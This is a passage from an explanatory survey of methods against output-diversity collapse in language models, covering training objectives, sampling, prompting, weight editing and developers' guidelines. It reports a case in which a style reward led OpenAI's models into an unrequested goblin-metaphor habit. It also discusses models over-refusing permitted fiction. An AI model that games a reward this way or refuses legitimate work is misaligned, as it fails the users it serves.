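If the novelty and quality scores are added, random words can score as well as a familiar joke that works. Multiplying the scores prevents this, because random words have zero quality and so score zero however unusual they are. CRPO has some protection because its scores only weight pairs in which people have already preferred one answer. Reinforcement learning has no similar protection against nonsense, since the model produces its own candidates.

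DARLING, which Tianjian Li and colleagues published in 2025, multiplies an answer's quality by its diversity score to set its reward. The model writes several answers to a request, and a trained classifier groups those that say essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. Li and colleagues found that DARLING improved both quality and variety in writing, compared with reinforcement learning for quality alone. In competition mathematics, it solved more problems both on the first attempt and over many attempts.

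The mathematics result makes sense because a wrong solution has zero quality, so it earns nothing for being unusual. If seven of eight answers are the same correct one and the eighth is wrong, each correct answer earns 1/7 and the wrong one earns 0.

Multiplying novelty by quality gives less protection against poor outputs when quality is a matter of degree. In the table, the fresh joke with a weak ending scores four times as high as the familiar joke, although many users would prefer the familiar one. The result also depends on the quality scale. If the reward model rates random words 0.3 instead of 0, their final score is 0.3, which also beats the familiar joke.

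*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* scores the diversity of a group of answers with the determinant of a table of their similarities. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. A single exact duplicate makes the determinant zero, no matter how varied the other answers are.

### Changing the target distribution

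With the methods above, researchers have to find out by experiment how often the trained model will give each good answer. Three other methods start from the distribution that training should produce and derive the objective from it. Under the usual KL penalty, the best solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward divided by β. Soft Preference Learning and mode anchored reward augmentation change this solution. Inverse probability scaling instead addresses the larger updates that already common answers get during training.

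#### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues give separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty. If w is the weight on varied output (entropy) and β the weight on staying close to the reference model, the best solution becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/w) · exp(r(x, y)/w)

When w equals β, this is the standard solution. A larger w shrinks the effect of differences in reward and makes the reference model's probabilities more even. In the earlier example of tea and coffee, 70% of raters preferred tea, but under the standard solution the model suggests tea 21% of the time at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 0.1. Under the new solution with w = 1 and β = 0.1, it suggests tea 65% of the time, close to the raters' 70%.

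Soft Preference Learning has an effect like raising the sampling temperature, but applied to whole answers. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, so one unlikely word can make the rest of the text incoherent. When Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, their DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 it still wrote about a Dr. Amelia, who "felded her sibling's warm hand" before the story turned into fragments of code. The model trained with Soft Preference Learning wrote readable stories about a Dr. Alanna and a Dr. Emma Hughes.

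Slocum and colleagues compared the methods on nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than ordinary temperature scaling on all nine pairings, and on six of them it beat every sampling method they tried. On the hardest school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, it solved 10% more problems than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. Plain DPO was best on easy and medium problems, where a second approach is seldom needed.

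Flattening the distribution makes bad answers more likely along with good ones. Suppose DPO gives one good joke a probability of 80%, another 19% and a broken joke 1%. Setting w to twice β takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The second joke rises to about 30%, but the broken one rises to 7%. Slocum and colleagues found that quality eventually fell as w increased. The best results came from values of w between β and 1. Setting w to 1 would reproduce the raters' own split.

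#### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues change the reward so that common answers lose their advantage during training. They build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each request and compares their rewards. They divide each answer's reward by its frequency in the group. Suppose a correct answer starts with a reward of 1, and that out of 16 answers, eight give one correct solution, two give another and six are wrong. The frequencies of the two correct solutions are 0.5 and 0.125, so each copy of the first gets 2 and each copy of the second gets 8, which gives both solutions a total of 16.

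Without a KL penalty, the simplified learner in Sinha and colleagues' analysis stops changing when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. An answer that earns 0.5 then appears half as often as one that earns 1. This favors high-reward answers much less sharply than exponential weighting does, but ten different answers that each earn 0.1 will together appear as often as one that earns 1.

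Sinha and colleagues tested the method on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid solutions and measured what share of those solutions each model found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some data | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that match a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 10% | 61% |

These gains are large, but they depend on the settings. On the causal puzzles, the share of solutions found ranged from 18% to 44% as Sinha and colleagues varied the group size and the minimum frequency, a floor that stops very rare answers from earning very large rewards. With groups of four answers, the method found 17.6% of the solutions, barely more than GRPO.

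The method also works only when answers repeat. Two stories almost never match word for word, so in a group of 16 stories each has a frequency of 1/16, every reward rises by the same factor, and the method has no effect. To use it for fiction, researchers would first need to sort stories into kinds, as DARLING's classifier does. Even in a small grid puzzle, where the method kept the model reaching two equally good endpoints about equally often, the model used only a few of the possible routes to each.

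#### Mode anchored reward augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues aim for a distribution in which every good answer is equally likely. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), begins with a threshold that separates good answers from the rest. Among the good answers in a batch, the one most probable under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives the reward

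R(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward.

Suppose two equally good jokes have base probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and both earn a reward of 1. The first is the anchor and gets no bonus. At β = 0.1, the second gets a bonus of 0.1 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.14. Under the standard formula, that bonus multiplies the second joke's odds relative to the first by exp(0.14/0.1), or about 4. The second joke started out a quarter as likely as the first, so the two are now equally likely.

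Unlike Soft Preference Learning, MARA does not raise the probability of bad answers. If half of the base model's output is failed jokes that receive a reward of 0, they make up about 0.003% of MARA's target distribution.

When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to output 1 or 2 at random, ordinary training nearly always produced a model that gave only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs produced models that gave both numbers almost equally often and still learned the required format.

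The results for chat are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot requests with two versions of MARA, one for the usual KL penalty and one for the KL penalty with its two distributions swapped. Both scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on a separate reward model. They averaged 4.1 and 4.6 distinct answers per request, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for ordinary methods, with an uncertainty of about 0.25 in each average. On average, their answers were no further apart in meaning than those produced after ordinary training, and were closer together than those the model gave before training.

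GX-Chen and colleagues also added MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for designing drug-like molecules. They tested it on two tasks, each with a reward function that combined estimates of how strongly a molecule binds to its target and how easily chemists could make it. Over five runs, MARA found an average of 1,796 different molecules that scored above 0.85 on the first task, compared with 1,614 for REINVENT alone, and 1,235 on the second, compared with 1,098. These differences are modest relative to the variation between runs. MARA did not find a wider range of structures. On the first task, it found about 6 molecules that differed substantially from one another, compared with 7 for REINVENT alone, and on the second both methods found 8.

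The objective would lead one to expect this pattern. MARA equalises the probabilities of individual outputs, and two molecules that differ by one atom are separate outputs. Similarly, a joke with ten possible wordings would get ten times the probability of a joke with only one. Sinha and colleagues report larger gains over REINVENT on tasks with the same names, but the baselines are too different to compare. On the second task, with a threshold of 0.8, REINVENT found about one molecule in Sinha and colleagues' tests and 5,433 in GX-Chen and colleagues'.

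A better target also helps only if the model can reach it. When β is small, MARA can have the problem that Dymetman describes in ordinary training, where a limited model gives up variety for a little more validity. If two jokes are equally good, telling only one of them lowers the objective by β × log 2. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.07, so dropping a joke raises the objective only if the share of jokes that work rises by about seven percentage points or more. At β = 0.001, the loss is 0.0007, so a model scores higher by always telling the same joke if that prevents one failure in a thousand.

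### Habits that the scores miss

These methods increase the kind of diversity they measure, which may not be the kind readers notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines stories' emotional arcs and types of opening, which counts of words and distances between embeddings can miss. Variety in both still collapsed in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

Rewarding a lively style can even create a new habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to overuse goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. That personality produced only 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions.

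OpenAI had used a reward for playful, nerdy style to train this personality. When its researchers compared answers to the same task, the reward tended to give higher scores to those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The reward was not meant to measure originality, but an originality reward could fail in the same way. A goblin metaphor may be original the first time it appears, but a reward that scores each answer separately will give it the same credit every time.

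DARLING compares only answers to the same request, which might not have revealed the model's habit of mentioning goblins. Sixteen explanations of a software bug could each use a different metaphor and still all include a goblin. To detect the habit, a developer would have to compare new answers with the model's earlier answers to other users.

The habit also spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, the use of creature words grew at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy instructions as with them. According to OpenAI, this happened because some of the rewarded answers later became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to use the words. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The researchers also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most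 mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the researchers found the cause. Although it never had the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding assistant, Codex, to avoid mentioning them.

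## Getting diversity back by prompting and sampling

Most people who use a language model cannot retrain it, but they can change how the software picks each token, word the request differently, or give the model other material to work from. If the model's weights are public, they can also edit those.

### Temperature and truncation

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

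The table uses invented probabilities for the last word of an old joke, in which the coffee calls the police because it got mugged. Four words make sense as the ending, and the table also includes 200 nonsensical words with a probability of 0.01% each. The last two columns add truncation rules, which discard unlikely tokens before the model samples one.

| Next word | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 2, top-p 0.9 | T = 2, min-p 0.1 |
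|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mugged | 60% | 38% | 21% | 23% | 44% |
| roasted | 25% | 21% | 13% | 15% | 28% |
| ground | 10% | 12% | 8% | 9% | 18% |
| steamed | 3% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 200 senseless words | 2% | 23% | 53% | 48% | 0% |

Doubling the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 raises the probability of "steamed", the rarest sensible word, from 3% to 5%. It raises the combined probability of the senseless words from 2% to 53%, because there are a great many of them, though each is still rare. The risk of a senseless word also accumulates over a text. If every choice in a 20-token joke looked like this one, the joke would avoid senseless words 67% of the time at T = 1 and about 0.5% of the time at T = 1.5.

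A fresh joke needs an unusual idea at one or two points and ordinary grammar everywhere else, but raising the temperature makes every word choice more random. That is how Slocum and colleagues' model, sampled at a high temperature, could keep the name Dr. Amelia while its story became incoherent.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At T = 2 the four sensible words have only 47% of the probability, so top-p also keeps 163 senseless ones to reach p. Min-p sampling keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as likely as the top one. With the fraction at 0.1, the cut-off is 2.1%, a tenth of the top word's 21%, and only the four sensible words pass it.

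This advantage depends on the order of the steps. If the software truncates before it applies the temperature, both rules keep only "mugged", "roasted" and "ground", and raising the temperature cannot bring the senseless words back.

#### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced the min-p sampler and reported that it produced better and more varied text than other samplers. The paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that the evidence did not support these claims about min-p.

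In the original study, 53 people rated samples for quality and diversity at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The paper left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the total. Its statistical test pooled all the settings, including one with top-p at 0.1, which in the coffee example would leave only "mugged". In the setting that Nguyen and colleagues considered the important one, min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons. After correction for the 12 tests, only its advantage in quality over plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. The study's software also truncated before applying the temperature, which gives top-p much the same protection as min-p.

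Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study with the temperature applied first. Min-p beat the other samplers in some high-temperature settings, but its ratings there were lower than at cooler settings for both diversity and quality, so anyone who wanted either would have done better with a lower temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine families and sizes of model on school mathematics, and min-p roughly matched the other samplers when all were tuned equally. Accuracy in mathematics is weak evidence about fiction, and a study of 53 people could miss a small benefit. The surviving part of the original claim is that min-p limits the harm of a very high temperature.

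Ordinary temperature changes also affect diversity much less than training does. When Karouzos and colleagues lowered the Olmo 3 base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, with a looser top-p setting, its outputs became 11% less diverse on average. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had reduced the Think models' diversity by 62%.

### Asking for a distribution

Some collapsed models barely vary when asked for one answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, at temperature 0.2, returned Chicago O'Hare for all 300 separate requests for a flight destination from Indianapolis. When asked once for a probability distribution over destinations, it returned a wide spread.

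Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to creative work with Verbalized Sampling, which they proposed as a remedy for typicality bias. The user prompts the model to write five responses, give each a numerical probability, and sample them at random from the full distribution. In a variant, the user requests responses from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. Lowering that limit increases diversity further.

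The argument for the method is that a collapsed model gives the most likely reply to any request, but the most likely reply depends on the kind of request. For "tell me a joke about coffee", the most likely reply is the most typical coffee joke. For "tell me five jokes about coffee", it is a list of different jokes, because people rarely write lists that repeat one item five times. If the request is for five jokes with their probabilities, the most likely reply, according to Zhang and colleagues, is a set of jokes that approximates the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

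Evidence for the last step comes from a test in which Claude 4 Sonnet named US states and wrote down a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities were close to how often each state's name appears in a large public collection of training text. States are a favourable case, though, because a model can learn how often each one is mentioned, and a new joke has no such frequency.

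#### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested Verbalized Sampling on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 responses per prompt. The responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, measured by average distance in meaning. When asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three times about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

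Part of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once, since the model then generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several request formats and found that asking for all the answers in a single prompt gave the most diverse set. The table shows how people in Zhang and colleagues' study rated the diversity of pairs of responses, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

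| | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list produced over 90% of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, where nearly all of it came from the probabilities.

Average distance also overstates the diversity of any method that produces lists. If a model returned the same five jokes in each of six calls, only 17% of the pairs among its 30 jokes would be identical, but a thousand users would see only five different jokes between them. Counting distinct answers is a stricter test. On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state", Verbalized Sampling produced more of the correct answers than plain lists did, and nearly all its answers were correct.

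The extra variety also helped in generating training data for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 competition problems by each method and fine-tuned smaller models on each set. Before this fine-tuning, the smaller models' average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 32.8%. It fell to 30.6% with the repetitive problems produced by requesting one at a time, and rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 37.5% with the best version of Verbalized Sampling.

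The stronger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller models in their families. Writing several responses at once lowered quality somewhat, but less in the larger models. Telling the larger models to reason step by step before responding raised quality. A language model assigned these quality scores, as the human raters judged only diversity.

### Can prompting undo the collapse?

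Karouzos and colleagues concluded from Olmo 3 that changing how a model is used cannot fix the collapse on its own. Zhang and colleagues' results on Tulu 3, which also has a public checkpoint for each training stage, seem to refute this. On the poem task, the base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at about 30% through every stage after the base model, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's score.

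The two groups measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues never changed the wording of the request, and the studies agree that most of the diversity is gone when the request stays the same. Zhang and colleagues changed the request and found that much of the missing diversity was still in the model.

In their own figures, Verbalized Sampling recovered only a little over half of the diversity that Tulu 3 had lost. It fully offset the further loss from DPO but only part of the loss from SFT, which also caused the largest loss in Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion therefore fits the evidence so far if it means that prompting cannot restore all the lost diversity, but it is too strong if it means that prompting cannot help. Neither group ran Verbalized Sampling on the Olmo 3 checkpoints, which would be a direct test.

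*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) also suggests that prompting alone does not recover all the lost diversity. Its method puts some of the base model's original layers back into the trained model. When both versions were given the Verbalized Sampling prompt, the models with restored layers gave more varied answers than the unmodified ones in all three model families tested, and their answers were still mostly correct.

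Users can also switch to a different model. Liu and colleagues compared 18 open models on requests from real chatbot conversations, with 50 answers per request. The best single model achieved 23.8% of the highest possible score for distinct, good answers. Choosing the best model for each request in hindsight would have raised this to 33.0%. A small program trained to predict the best model for each request reached 26.3%, achieving about a quarter of the possible gain.

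### Editing the weights

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights without further training. They run the model on pairs of contrasting instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". They roughly estimate each weight's importance for an instruction by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal passing through it. They then scale up the weights that rank near the top for the creative instructions but not for the others.

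Editing six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters raised their scores on the Divergent Association Task by up to 14 percentile points on the human scale. That alone is weak evidence, since random dictionary words score even higher. But the edited models also repeated themselves less. The ten most common words made up about a quarter of the unedited models' answers, and editing cut that share by 10 percentage points. Before editing, "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were common in all three model families.

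Schapiro and colleagues also recruited 720 people to rate ideas for game-show challenges and unusual uses for everyday objects. Raters found the edited models' uses more original (by 0.36 standard deviations on average) and more surprising (by 0.43), but less useful. One suggestion, to hollow out a book and fit it with wooden strips to make a giant marimba, scored 1.12 standard deviations above the raters' average for originality and 0.42 below it for usefulness.

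Schapiro and colleagues regard the loss of usefulness as an expected side effect of editing, because originality and usefulness already conflicted in the unedited models' answers (correlation −0.49). That correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in either rating, so plenty of answers could still be both original and useful. To test whether editing produces more of these answers, Schapiro and colleagues measured how far the best answers extend on originality, surprise and usefulness together. The edited models scored 15.2% higher, but a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The results therefore show that editing increases originality while reducing usefulness, but don't yet show that it can improve both at once.

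Editing also reduced the models' factual knowledge. Their accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by about 3 percentage points. When Schapiro and colleagues left the weights that seemed important for the exam unedited, accuracy fell slightly further. They infer that creativity and factual recall depend on the same weights, though they acknowledge that their crude measure of importance may explain the result.

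### What users supply

All of these methods draw on what is already in the model. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied what people add, using Moltbook, a social network of AI agents that people set up and steer. Across 30,076 regularly active agents, an agent's own posts tended to become more alike over the weeks, and agents also grew slightly more like one another. But about 13% of agents ranked in the top fifth for both the variety of their own posts and their distance from other agents' posts. Novelty here means difference from what the other agents wrote that week, and the measure does not include quality.

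Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 agent owners and surveyed 53. Owners whose agents produced varied output were more likely than the others to judge their agent by its originality (69% against 39%). They did not step in significantly more often, but of those who had made changes, 39% had most recently changed the agent's model settings, tools or sources of information. Only 6% of the other owners who had made changes had done the same, and they more often adjusted the agent's stored memory. One man had set his agent to discuss the cost of food, noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff", and widened its subject to finance.

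Making an agent's posts varied seemed to take different material from making them distinctive. Two owners fed their agents books, history, philosophy and current events. Both agents' posts were more varied than almost any others on the site, but only about average in distinctiveness. The owners of the agents that did stand out drew on their own particular interests. One supplied theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs, and advised others to "feed it something that is not about AI".

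These are associations in a small group, and Lai and colleagues chose whom to interview based on how novel the agents already were. The agents also ran on different models, which may explain some of the differences. Moltbook does not record whether an owner drafted or edited a post, so some of the agents' novelty may come from their owners' writing.

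## What developers' written guidelines say about originality

Companies that train language models also write guidelines for how the models should behave, including when to be inventive and when to do exactly what someone asked. OpenAI calls its guidelines the Model Spec. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its guidelines a constitution and released a new version in January 2026.

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to be creative where that suits the task, as in brainstorming, entertainment and art. They should aim for "delightful surprise" and take some risks while staying truthful, clear and useful. This guidance is close to psychologists' standard definition of creativity. OpenAI mentions no change to it in the summaries of later updates in its *Model Release Notes*.

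In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a witty name for a podcast about Las Vegas real estate. OpenAI approves of "The House Always Wins" and rejects "vegas living" as a cliché. The approved name is an old gambling saying with a second meaning, so it may be new only to the user. The guidance also applies to one conversation at a time, so a model that suggested "The House Always Wins" to everyone with such a podcast would still be following the guidance, even though repeating the same answer in this way is mode collapse.

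*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because a rule can lead to a poor result in a situation its writers did not foresee. It asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed.

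### Whose instructions come first

OpenAI assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one at the higher level.

| Level | Who sets it | Example in creative work |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, for all conversations | No sexual content involving minors, even in fiction |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary it between products | No erotica or extreme gore, except in suitable contexts |
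| Developer | The business that builds a product on the model | Reply only with a single haiku |
| User | The person using the product | Write me a sonnet |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context alone can override | Be creative |

OpenAI also puts some of its defaults at the user level. Under one of them, the model should not overstep, for example by changing the content of a text that a user only wants reformatted. This default outranks the guideline to be creative, so a model shouldn't improve a text in ways that nobody requested. Users can override such defaults by asking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them, a request that generally outranks the default against abuse.

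A developer's rule can also prevent the model from giving a user variety. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test in which a developer has set up "HaikuBot" to answer only with a single haiku. When a user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from, the only correct response is one haiku.

Anthropic similarly says Claude should usually trust Anthropic most, then operators (Anthropic's word for developers), then users. Claude should generally follow an operator's odd or restrictive instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. But Askell and colleagues don't make the order strict. Operators cannot take away certain protections for users, and Claude may refuse a request from Anthropic itself if it seems unethical.

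### A sonnet with a broken line

A user might ask for a sonnet about a grandfather who died mid-sentence. A traditional English sonnet has 14 lines of iambic pentameter, each with ten syllables that alternate between unstressed and stressed. If the model's best draft stops six syllables into its last line, whether it should keep that line depends on the instructions.

If the user asked only for "a sonnet", regular metre is a convention that poets have often broken. Shakespeare wrote Sonnet 145 in lines of eight syllables. Both companies' guidelines allow the short line because it serves the purpose of the poem. The model should point out the irregularity so that the user can ask for a regular version.

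The model doesn't need to ask about metre before writing a sonnet. OpenAI tells it to weigh the inconvenience of a question against the harm of a wrong guess, and the user can read a finished sonnet in a minute. A question is more useful when the model lacks information it needs for a good answer. When a user wants a Valentine's card for a husband, for example, OpenAI wants the model to ask about tone and shared memories, because a generic card would be little help.

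If the user asked for strict iambic pentameter, the model should keep to it. OpenAI wants the best answer that fits the requested format. Askell and colleagues want Claude to voice any disagreement about how to do a task but then do it the user's way. Under either guideline, the model could write the regular sonnet and mention that a shorter last line might be stronger.

The developer's instructions may determine whether the model can depart from convention before the user writes anything. If an app teaches regular metre and its developer requires it in every poem, the model should normally write full metrical lines even when the user asks it to break the metre.

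Finally, the user may have written the sonnet, including the broken line, and asked only for a spelling check. The model should then leave the line unchanged, though in a chat it can mention the problem. OpenAI has a similar example about feedback, in which a user shares a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. In the approved reply, the model calls this "perfectly fine for a modern haiku" and suggests trying the pattern. OpenAI counts a reply that praises the poem without mentioning the pattern as a violation.

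A short line can also be a mistake, since models sometimes miscount syllables. When a user wants a poem with exactly 9 or 13 syllables in every line, OpenAI wants the model to warn that the count may be wrong. Without a note, a reader can't tell whether the model broke the rule on purpose or by mistake.

### Limits on fiction, and refusing too much

Some limits apply whatever the artistic purpose. OpenAI bans sexual content involving minors in all circumstances, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse it even when an operator gives a seemingly legitimate reason. OpenAI's models also must not give detailed, usable instructions for causing serious harm. A thriller can show a character building a bomb, but it can't include steps that a reader could follow. Another root-level rule protects creators' rights, so the model should refuse to reproduce a copyrighted song's full lyrics. OpenAI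 therefore treats copying protected work much more strictly than writing clichés.

The limits on erotica and gore are harder to apply. OpenAI makes an exception for artistic contexts, but when a user asks for a "steamy story" about two people having sex on a train, the approved response leaves out the explicit details. A short story is a work of art by most definitions, so the exception evidently doesn't cover all fiction. A novelist would struggle to predict which scenes qualify. In the same document, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to allow more of this material in age-appropriate settings.

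What a model may write also depends on the audience. Anthropic lets operators turn on depictions of violence in fiction, but Claude can still hold back if the user seems to be a minor or the content would incite violence. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles under which its models should refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with users aged 13 to 17.

A cautious model can also refuse fiction that the rules allow, such as a poisoning scene for a crime writer. Under the ban on usable instructions, the model must leave out a working recipe for the poison but can still write the murder.

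OpenAI and Anthropic both regard excessive caution as a failure. OpenAI tells its models never to refuse unless a rule requires it. In one example, a user wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and the model should supply them because readers of satire don't expect the figures to be true. At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues write that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm and that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

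General tests of compliance are too coarse to show how often models refuse legitimate fiction. Guo and Wolfe's test has 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three prompts per part.

### From the document to the model

A written guideline affects a model mainly through training. OpenAI planned to have researchers and data annotators use its 2024 draft *LLM Specification* as a guide when creating data for RLHF. Anthropic also uses its constitution in training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its instructions. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had used the document in training.

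A model that can recite a guideline may still not follow it. In preference training, a guideline to be original changes the model's behaviour only if it changes which answers get higher rewards. Suppose following the guideline adds 0.05 to a fresh joke's reward, but raters' preference for familiar jokes lowers it by 0.10. The guideline has halved the familiar joke's advantage, but training will still favour that joke.

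OpenAI's trouble with goblins is a real example of a reward producing something that the written instructions had not asked for.

Guo and Wolfe measured how well models follow the Model Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking grade their responses. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. In the section that includes the creativity guideline, GPT-5 Thinking scored almost 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. That section also covers accuracy, formatting and overstepping, so the improvement may have little to do with creativity. Each response is also graded separately, so the test would not detect whether a model suggests the same witty podcast name to everyone.

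*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against developers' own guidelines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's guidelines. In the main comparison, the same model wrote and judged the responses, so a misreading of the guidelines that affected both steps could go undetected.

### An assistant that disagrees

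An assistant can follow every instruction and still challenge a user's ideas. OpenAI wants its models to act like conscientious employees, who push back politely when necessary and don't flatter. In 2025, Bouter and Saunders's *When AI Says No* tested whether a critical assistant helps people write more creative stories.

Bouter and Saunders gave 22 people a short story without its ending and asked each to write three endings. Llama 3.1 then commented on the endings. The researchers had instructed it to be agreeable with some participants and to dissent with the others, using phrases such as "devil's advocate" for the dissent. Everyone then wrote three more endings, with the option of revising the first ones, and tried to be as creative as possible. Three experts in literature, linguistics and the performing arts ranked the final endings by creativity.

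On average, the experts ranked endings from the dissenting group higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.111). It was significant in only one of the three experts' rankings. The p-value comes from a test for an advantage for dissent only, and it would have roughly doubled in a test for a difference in either direction. The comparison also used only the final endings, so the dissenting group may have ranked higher because it included better writers.

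Participants found the agreeable assistant somewhat easier to use. Those who used the dissenting one reported slightly more anxiety, though this difference could also be due to chance. Several people thought the interaction was too short to be useful because they received only one round of comments.

The study is therefore weak evidence that criticism helps. It doesn't test whether a model should depart from a request, because the dissenting assistant followed its instructions and the participants decided what to do with its comments. A model that broke the metre of a sonnet against the user's wishes would be overriding the user's decision.

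### Coding and reasoning before prose

Written guidelines also compete with a company's other priorities. At a developer event in early 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy". Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he admitted the company had "screwed up" the model's writing by prioritising coding and reasoning. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* quotes him as hoping that future versions would be much better at writing than GPT-4.5, an older model.

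The Model Spec already contained the guideline to be creative when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, so it did not prevent the decline that Altman described. Altman attributed that decline to a choice about where the company put its effort. A company with more time or staff might have improved both prose and code, so his explanation doesn't show that the two conflict within a model.

In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make its replies easier to read and more natural, with fewer long answers and fewer bullet points. These changes may make the writing less unwieldy, but not necessarily more original.

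## Quality-diversity search in writing and design

The methods described so far change the model or the wording of a request. Another option is to put the model inside a search program, which runs it hundreds or thousands of times, stores some of the results and uses them as starting points for new ones. Quality-diversity search is one such method, and it keeps the best result found of each kind instead of one best result overall. Someone who wants a short story might choose between the best romance and the best horror story the program found.

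Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary algorithms, which engineers use to design things such as robots and electronic circuits. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidates. It makes new ones by randomly altering one candidate (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover), usually choosing the better candidates as parents.

### Novelty search

Choosing parents by how close they come to a goal can lead a search into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers together, which seems to trap them further, so a search that rewarded only movement apart would never find the way out.

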